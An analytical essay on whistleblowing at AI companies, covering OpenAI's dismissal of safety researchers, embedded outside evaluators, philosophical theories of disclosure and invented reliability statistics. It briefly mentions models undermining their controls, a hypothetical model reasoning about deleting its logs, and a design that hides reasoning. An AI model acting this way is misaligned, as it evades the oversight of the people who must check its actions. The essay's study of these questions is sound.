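If a company that never retaliates fires a researcher who raises a concern about once a month, there is a 63 percent chance that the dismissal will come within 30 days of a concern. For someone who objects about once a year, the chance is only 8 percent, so a dismissal soon after an objection is much stronger evidence of retaliation. This is also a problem for Ganz and Koch's proposal to presume retaliation when a dismissal comes within 90 days of a report. If each monthly concern counted as a report, the presumption would cover about 95 percent of the first researcher's possible dismissals, including justified ones.

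A comparison with other employees would usually be better evidence. If OpenAI only warned a salesperson who sent a similar document to a customer without permission, it would need to explain why it treated a safety researcher more harshly. Korbak and colleagues hint at this argument when they write that conduct considered normal a month earlier had become grounds for sudden dismissal. But OpenAI has the disciplinary records, and the three researchers could probably get them only by suing. None of them appears to have done so by early December.

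Comparisons can also weaken a suspicion. Wang coined the term "pacing", which was later popularized by *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition that 394 OpenAI employees signed. If OpenAI were firing people merely for agreeing with the petition, it would have dismissed far more than three. It could still have treated Wang differently because she was more prominent.

### Evaluators inside OpenAI since November

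OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated November 16, that four outside organizations would work inside the company. The terms below come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the excerpts quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
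|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception and similar behavior | Six weeks from early December; no payment from OpenAI |
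| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, which has not happened. They had also feared that outside auditors would get more limited access, and this proved more accurate. Transluce writes that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four auditors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read internal Slack messages. Korbak called Altman's September pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was quietly walking back. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for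 this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Under the program's new rules, OpenAI approves certain employees in advance to speak with Apollo's team. If anyone else approaches the team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. NPR reports that the assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

These rules would have spared a contact like Korbak some uncertainty, because an approved employee at least knows he is allowed to talk. They help much less when an employee who isn't on the list notices something alarming. That employee can't speak to Apollo privately, so an embedded evaluator is a poor recipient for an anonymous warning.

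Apollo's publications also may not use information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for two days during a test. Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring records and publish what it found. Without access to those records, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's statement. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so publicly and explain how this limited its conclusions.

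The attestation rule is a reasonable protection against employees who are wrong or have seen only part of a project. But OpenAI can tell from the request that somebody has talked, and if only three approved employees worked on that test, the company could quickly guess who.

The agreements also let OpenAI ask for confidential details to be cut from the reports, though Apollo says it can't do so simply because a finding is unfavorable. Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. One of the models in the Hugging Face incident was unreleased, so the public might never hear what an embedded evaluator had learned about a model like it. However, Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, and can take disagreements about access or redactions directly to the committee. An employee's warning to Transluce could therefore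 reach OpenAI's directors even if it never appeared in the public report.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the general rules the researchers requested for working with outside safety organizations. The new protocols cover the four embedded evaluators. An employee who took over Balesni's work with other companies would still need managers to say, preferably in writing, what he could send to those companies.

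## When disclosure is justified

Whistleblower statutes determine whether a company may punish an employee for a disclosure, but not whether the employee should make it. American law would not have protected Lemoine for publishing the LaMDA transcript or an employee for leaking Meta's chatbot rules to the press, yet most people would judge the two very differently. Since the early 1980s, business ethicists have argued about when an employee may warn the public about a danger and when an employee must. The cases from 2022 to 2026 are a good test of their answers.

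### De George's conditions

The standard answer comes from the philosopher Richard De George, who worked it out in an article on the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire in a rear collision. Lee (2006), in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, quotes the list. An employee of a large company *may* go public about the safety of a product if

1. the product will do serious and considerable harm;
2. the employee has told their superiors; and
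3. having got no satisfaction from them, the employee has exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board of directors.

An employee *must* go public only if two further conditions hold:

4. the employee has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that they are right and the company is wrong; and
5. there is strong evidence that publicity will in fact prevent the harm.

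The list is based on the idea that a duty to prevent harm can outweigh loyalty to an employer if the harm is great enough, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics* explains. De George also considers how much an employee would sacrifice by speaking up, since people don't have to make huge sacrifices for strangers. In a later version of the theory, paraphrased in Kenyon's *Repercussions and responsibility*, the last condition also requires the personal risk to be reasonable.

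Shane Jones comes close to meeting De George's conditions for permissible disclosure. He spent three months trying Microsoft's internal channels, but he wrote to the board and the Federal Trade Commission on the same day, so strictly speaking he had not exhausted those channels. De George sets no deadline, and a company could keep an employee waiting for as long as it claimed to be investigating. Three months seems long enough. Jones probably had no duty to go public, though, because he could not have had strong evidence beforehand that Microsoft would block some of the prompts, as it did within days.

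Lemoine's case shows a worse gap in De George's list, where the quality of an employee's evidence affects only whether they *must* speak. Suppose Lemoine had also written to the board of Google's parent company and got no answer. The only remaining objection to publication would have been that the harm was not real, and he was certain that it was. This is a weak safeguard, because anyone who is certain of the harm will believe they have met the condition. A better rule for disclosures to the press would require good evidence before the employee goes public at all. *Corporate whistleblowing* (Novakovic, 2023) lists documented evidence among the things to have first, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on loyalty likewise asks for reasons strong enough to defend in public.

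De George wrote the list for public disclosure. A confidential report to a regulator does less damage if it turns out to be wrong, so it should require less evidence. The list also fits uncertain dangers badly. Taken literally, it covers only harm that a product *will* do, which excludes a 5 percent chance of a catastrophe, even though that may be far worse than a certain but modest injury.

### Davis's objection and the complicity theory

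The philosopher Michael Davis thinks the standard theory misdescribes the people it is about. Davis (1996), in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, argues that the exceptions are numerous enough to swamp the rule. He has three main complaints:

- **Burden.** The theory treats whistleblowing as a way of helping strangers at an acceptable cost, but whistleblowers often pay for it with their careers.
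- **Missing harm.** Much of what they reveal is deceit, waste or injustice, and nobody has been injured.
- **Failure.** They rarely have good evidence that speaking will prevent anything, and often it doesn't.

His test case is Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who opposed the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* and testified to a presidential commission after it broke apart in 1986. Boisjoly's testimony could not save the crew, who were already dead.

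Davis bases the duty on the employee's own part in the wrong. Whistleblowers are usually deeply involved in what they reveal, he writes in a passage that Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing* quotes, so their obligation comes from "complicity in wrongdoing rather than from the ability to prevent harm". In Kenyon's paraphrase, an employee must blow the whistle if

- they belong to the organization voluntarily and learned of the problem through their involvement in it;
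- they believe that the organization is doing something morally wrong;
- they believe that their own involvement contributes to the wrong, which will probably continue unless they report it; and
- these beliefs are both justified and true.

This fits OpenAI's exit agreements better than De George's list does. The agreements injured nobody, but they made former employees' silence misleading, and each person who signed contributed a little to that. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign makes sense as a refusal to take part, whether or not he expected it to change anything.

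Safety evaluators may have the clearest duty under Davis's theory. Suppose a company announces that a model passed a dangerous-capability test, and the employee who ran the test knows it failed. Her work makes the false statement believable. De George would release her from the duty to speak if she had good reason to think nobody would act. Davis would still hold her to it, and he seems right here, because she would be correcting a falsehood that relies on her own work.

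The complicity theory also has problems. It covers only current insiders, so, as the Stanford Encyclopedia's article on business ethics notes, it leaves out Jeffrey Wigand, who exposed the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, and Edward Snowden. In AI it would leave out Kokotajlo, Saunders and Coxon, who all gave their public warnings after leaving. Counting past contributions could fix this, since a model stays in use after someone who helped train it resigns. The requirement that the beliefs be *true* is harder to fix. It may be a fair standard for judging an employee years later, but an employee deciding whether to disclose can rely only on the evidence available at the time.

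Defenders of De George reply that Davis misreads both the theory and his own examples. Boisjoly's testimony could not save that crew, but it might have saved the next one. De George's theory is about when people have a *duty* to speak, so examples of people who spoke without one do not refute it. Jones apparently did not help build the image generator, so he had no duty under Davis's theory either, but he was still right to warn people about it.

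The two theories are easier to combine than this dispute suggests. The size of the danger helps determine whether a disclosure is worth the damage it does, and complicity helps determine who should make it. How safely a person can speak should matter too. Kenyon argues that people with more privilege should have a greater duty to report, because they are likely to suffer less for it. A senior researcher with savings and a permanent right to live in the country has less excuse for silence than a new hire on a work visa.

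A job title probably matters less than either. *Ethics and the organizational person* (1991), a defense of De George, argues that engineers have no greater duty to protect the public than any other employee in the same position. On that view, a programmer who happens to see an alarming test log has the same reason to report it as the safety team does. But if the danger involved no violation of the law, SB 53 would protect only the safety team.

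### What an employee owes the company

All of this assumes that disclosure needs a justification. Many business ethicists think it does because employees owe their firm some loyalty, which counts against disclosure but can be outweighed. Others, such as Ronald Duska, reply that employment is just an exchange of money for labor and creates no duty of loyalty.

Even people who accept a duty of loyalty disagree about what it forbids. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on loyalty describes a "loyal opposition", which criticizes an organization in ways compatible with its interests. Robert Larmer goes further in a 1992 paper listed on PhilArchive, arguing that whistleblowing is entirely compatible with loyalty to an employer. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to OpenAI's board about weak security fits this view well, since protecting its secrets was in the company's interest. The view is harder to apply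 to Coxon, who objected to the race that both of his employers were in.

An employee may also owe something to colleagues. External investigations and lost business can hurt people who did nothing wrong, and disclosure can also cause less obvious harm. Three OpenAI safety researchers say the report based on the Astra leak undermined their work, though the leaker may have meant to help them.

A confidentiality agreement gives the employer a stronger claim than loyalty does, because the employee actually made a promise. Novakovic argues that someone who justifiably breaks a promise can still have a "moral residue", such as an obligation to apologize or compensate. For an AI company employee, this could mean revealing no more than the warning requires and telling the company what they revealed, so that it can change a password or fix a flaw. Someone who made a promise under threat, like the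 people who signed OpenAI's exit agreements, owes the company much less.

Secrecy also has a public benefit. LawAI argues that a developer has less reason to invest in research if its discoveries will soon reach competitors. This is a good reason to protect training methods, but it hardly justifies concealing that a finished model failed a safety test.

Another approach treats reporting as part of the job. According to Jing's *Speaking Truth to Power?*, the philosophers Emanuela Ceva and Michele Bocchiola see whistleblowing as a way for an organization to correct itself, since its members depend on one another to perform their roles properly. Korbak's "Talking to METR was my job" is close to this view. Jing objects that this approach works only in organizations that are already transparent and accountable. Korbak's dismissal illustrates the problem, because the company that gave him the role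 could also decide afterward how he should have performed it.

### The cases compared

The table leaves out concerns that managers quietly fixed, so its cases are not a representative sample. Public Concern at Work, a British charity, advised more than 14,000 whistleblowers over 20 years. Its *Whistleblowing the inside story* reports that the vast majority of callers raised their concern only internally.

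| Case | Information disclosed | Recipient | Internal routes tried? | Could outsiders check it? | Confidential matter exposed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lemoine, 2022 | Edited LaMDA transcript | Press and public | Yes, up to a vice president | No, LaMDA was unreleased | Conversations with an unreleased product | Google fired him; hardly any researchers agreed |
| Jones, 2023–24 | Harmful pictures; Microsoft's handling of his reports | OpenAI, lawmakers, FTC, press | Yes, including the board | The pictures, yes; the handling, no | Very little | Microsoft blocked some prompts; he kept his job |
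| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Memo on weak security; a brainstorming document | OpenAI's board; outside researchers | Yes, for the memo | No | Disputed | OpenAI fired him |
| Exit agreements, 2024 | Contract terms and letters to departing staff | Vox; the SEC | At least one person contested the terms | Yes, from the documents | The agreements | OpenAI dropped the terms within days |
| GPT-4 test in India, 2024 | Claim that Microsoft had skipped proper testing | New York Times | An employee had told a director | Not at the time | That a review had not taken place | Microsoft denied that the test used GPT-4, then confirmed it |
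| "Right to warn" letter, 2024 | General concerns and four requests | Public | Not stated | Only in part | None | Anthropic later relaxed its exit terms; OpenAI already had |
| Meta's chatbot rules, 2025 | Passages allowing romantic talk with children | Reuters | Unknown | Yes, once Meta confirmed them | Internal rules | Meta deleted the passages; officials investigated |
| Astra, 2026 | Use of a design that hides some reasoning | The Information | Unknown | OpenAI's staff confirmed limited use | A design choice useful to competitors | OpenAI released the model two days later |
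| Coxon, 2026 | His judgment of the danger | Public | Unknown | What colleagues believe, partly; the forecast, no | Little or none | Wide attention, no agreed response |
| Korbak and Balesni, 2026 | Material for outside safety work | METR; Balesni's recipients are not public | Both say they kept to company policy or informed managers | No | Not public | OpenAI fired both |

Companies backed down fastest over the exit agreements, Meta's rules and Jones's pictures. In each case, a reporter could produce proof that the company could not plausibly deny, and the fix was easy, such as deleting a clause or blocking a few words. By contrast, OpenAI's staff confirmed the central fact about Astra almost at once, but the company released the model anyway, because giving up the design would have been expensive and experts disagreed about how much harm it did.

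Whether outsiders could check a claim doesn't tell us whether it was true. The claim about the Indian test was at least partly true but had little effect while Microsoft was denying it. A long effort to use internal channels doesn't make a claim more reliable either. Lemoine raised his concern with senior managers for months and was almost certainly wrong. Meeting De George's conditions about superiors and boards has some value because it gives the company a chance to respond, but it isn't evidence of a hazard.

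Employees who exposed more secret material were not clearly more likely to be fired. The four people OpenAI and Google fired in these cases had all shared something with outsiders under their own names, but Jones did the same and still works at Microsoft. Nobody knows whether the anonymous sources faced consequences. With so few cases, the employer's temperament may matter as much as anything the employee did.

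### Misleading disclosures

An honest employee with real documents can still leave people believing something false, in at least four ways.

An employee can misread a genuine transcript. Lemoine took LaMDA's statements about its feelings as reports of feelings. A tester might make a more ordinary mistake by reading "I could just delete the logs" in a model's reasoning and concluding that it deleted them, when it didn't. The sentence shows that the model considered the option, but the tester would need to check the server records to see what it did. Before reporting, an employee should ask what else could have produced the same output and whether a colleague can rule it out.

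If a model does something alarming once in 1,000 conversations, a team that runs 5,000 will probably collect about five frightening transcripts. All five would be authentic, but publishing them without the total would suggest that the model behaves this way constantly. Companies can mislead in the same way by publishing only the conversations that went well. Employees and companies can both avoid this by giving the number of attempts and explaining how they chose the examples.

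**Results without test conditions.** Suppose a leaked slide shows that a model completed 60 percent of a set of hacking tasks. If the testers gave it 30 independent attempts at each task and counted any success, a model that succeeds only 3 percent of the time would score

1 − 0.97^30 ≈ 60%

Which number matters depends on how many times an attacker can try. The risk is 60 percent if the attacker can retry all night, but closer to 3 percent if the first failure sets off an alarm. Safeguards matter as much as the number of attempts. OpenAI had lowered its models' guardrails for the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, so scores from that test would overstate what an ordinary customer could get the models to do. They might still be a fair guide to what thieves could do with a stolen copy.

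**True facts can suggest a false conclusion.** An employee might accurately report that the company removed a safety filter a week before launch, without knowing that another team had installed a better one. This kind of misleading report is the hardest to prevent, because the employee can't include a fact they don't know. Companies also mislead with true statements, and with less excuse. OpenAI said it had never canceled anyone's vested equity, which was apparently true, but it would have been a poor guide to whether employees felt free to refuse the exit agreement.

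Asking someone who knows the rest of the project makes up for the missing filter. A regulator can do this by demanding records. An employee can sometimes ask a colleague before going outside the company, although the question may reveal that a report is coming.

### Details that help attackers

An accurate disclosure can also do harm, for example by revealing a working method for getting past a model's safeguards. The usual remedy for a misleading claim is to publish the exact prompt and settings so that skeptics can try to reproduce the result, but this makes the harm worse because attackers could reproduce it too.

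An employee can often tell the company and a regulator how to trigger the behavior, while telling the public only what the model did and how serious it was. Jones, for example, publicized the pictures but not his bypass technique.

Software security researchers commonly tell the vendor about a flaw first and publish the details only after a fix or a deadline. That works for a filter the company can repair, but much less well for a model whose weights anyone can download. There may be no way to fix the copies already in circulation, and if so, the details should probably stay private permanently.

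### An illustrative calculation

Why the recipient matters so much is easier to see with numbers. The following figures are invented, and nobody knows the true ones.

Suppose that employees at AI companies make 1,000 worrying observations in a year, and 50 of them are real hazards. The employees judge well, reporting 80 percent of the real hazards and only 10 percent of the harmless observations. That produces 40 true reports and 95 false ones, so only about 30 percent of the reports are right. Most of the reports are false despite the employees' good judgment because harmless observations outnumber real hazards 19 to 1.

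If the reports go to a competent recipient, which passes on 90 percent of the true ones and 10 percent of the false ones, about 79 percent of the reports it passes on are true, but it fails to pass on 4 real hazards. The table also includes a *captured* recipient, one that serves the companies it is supposed to watch. It passes on 30 percent of the true reports and 5 percent of the false ones.

| | Real hazards | Harmless | Share that are real |
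|---|---|---|---|
| All observations | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| Employees report | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| Competent recipient passes on | 36 | 9.5 | 79% |
| Competent recipient sets aside | 4 | 85.5 | 4% |
| Captured recipient passes on | 12 | 4.75 | 72% |
| Captured recipient sets aside | 28 | 90.25 | 24% |

A regulator should tolerate 70 percent of its reports being wrong, because a 30 percent chance of a serious hazard justifies an investigation and a false report only takes some staff time. A newspaper that published all 135 reports would raise 95 false alarms, and readers would soon learn to ignore the 40 real ones. Reporters do check their stories, and for a claim that anyone can reproduce, such as Jones's pictures, they may filter nearly as well as a regulator. They usually can't do so for an internal evaluation, so going to the press first does the most damage in those cases.

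The case for public disclosure depends partly on whether the recipient can act before the harm occurs. If the competent recipient takes six months, and a quarter of the hazards it passes on cause harm before then, 9 of its 36 warnings arrive too late. Together with the 4 it missed, that means 13 of the 40 true reports, about a third, do no good. An employee who knows that a dangerous release is two weeks away has a much better case for going public than one who reports the same flaw in a model a year from release.

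Capture is a harder problem because outsiders would struggle to notice it. When the captured recipient raises an alarm, it is right 72 percent of the time, almost as often as the competent one, but it stays quiet about 28 real hazards. Counting its mistaken alarms would not reveal the hazards it missed. Someone would have to review the reports it set aside.

Those rejected reports also help determine when an employee may go public after a channel has "failed". If a competent recipient has examined a report and rejected it, there is only about a 4 percent chance that the hazard is real. If the recipient was captured, the chance is 24 percent, not much lower than before the review. An employee should therefore take a careful rejection seriously, even if they still disagree, and give little weight to one that comes without questions or reasons.

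### What the safeguards can do

A **reasonable belief** standard protects true reports, though it does not filter out many false ones, since most of the 95 people who were wrong in the example may have been reasonable. If the law covered only people who turned out to be right, each reporter would face a 70 percent chance of having no protection, and many who had found real hazards would stay silent. If fear halved both reporting rates, 30 percent of reports would still be correct, but 30 real hazards would go unreported instead of 10.

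Ganz and Koch would take a person's expertise into account, sensibly expecting more from an evaluator than from a receptionist. They would also protect people regardless of motive, which seems right for AI because a resentful employee's test logs are as informative as anyone else's. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on loyalty similarly holds that motive may have more to do with whether a whistleblower deserves praise than with whether the disclosure was justified. But it adds that a compromised motive can damage a whistleblower's credibility, which is another reason to rely on evidence that others can check.

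With **graduated channels**, an employee goes to the company first, then to an authority, and only then to the public. This lets someone correct an error before it spreads, but it works only if each stage has a deadline. Kenyon also points out that reporting internally is riskier for some employees than for others, and that managers may find it easier to silence a junior employee than a senior one. An employee who expects to be silenced should be able to start with the authority.

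A second authority may be more useful than an early right to publish. If it were as competent as the first, made unrelated mistakes, and reviewed the 89.5 reports the first had set aside, it would catch 3.6 of the 4 missed hazards and pass on 8.55 false reports. About 30 percent of the reports it passed on would be correct. In practice the gain would be smaller, because two agencies that read the same documents and consult the same experts will make some of the same mistakes.

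Redaction protects trade secrets and keeps dangerous methods from attackers, but it can also remove the facts a reader needs to check the claim. An employee should keep the full version, with a lawyer if necessary, so that an authority can compare it with the redacted one.

**Attached test conditions** are probably the cheapest safeguard. A useful report would give

- the version of the model and the date;
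- which safeguards were on;
- how many attempts the testers made and how many succeeded;
- how they scored the results and chose any examples; and
- what the employee did not see.

Including these details addresses the problem of selected transcripts and unexplained scores fairly well. It helps much less when the employee has misunderstood the output, though it gives someone else a chance to notice the mistake. Some of the details could be confidential, which is another reason to send them to an authority rather than a newspaper.

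**A recipient with technical staff** makes the other measures worthwhile. Given 40 true reports and 95 false ones, an office that can't tell real hazards from false alarms might pass on half of each, or 20 true and 47.5 false. The reports it passed on would be no more reliable than those it received, and half of the real hazards would be lost. Ganz and Koch recommend that any agency receiving AI reports have technical expertise or ready access to it, publish anonymized figures on the reports it receives and their outcomes, and meet deadlines for replying. LawAI adds that a designated government office could ease companies' worries about trade secrets, especially if it were the only legally protected recipient. Protecting only reports to that office is risky, because employees would have no other protected way to report if it were slow or captured by industry.
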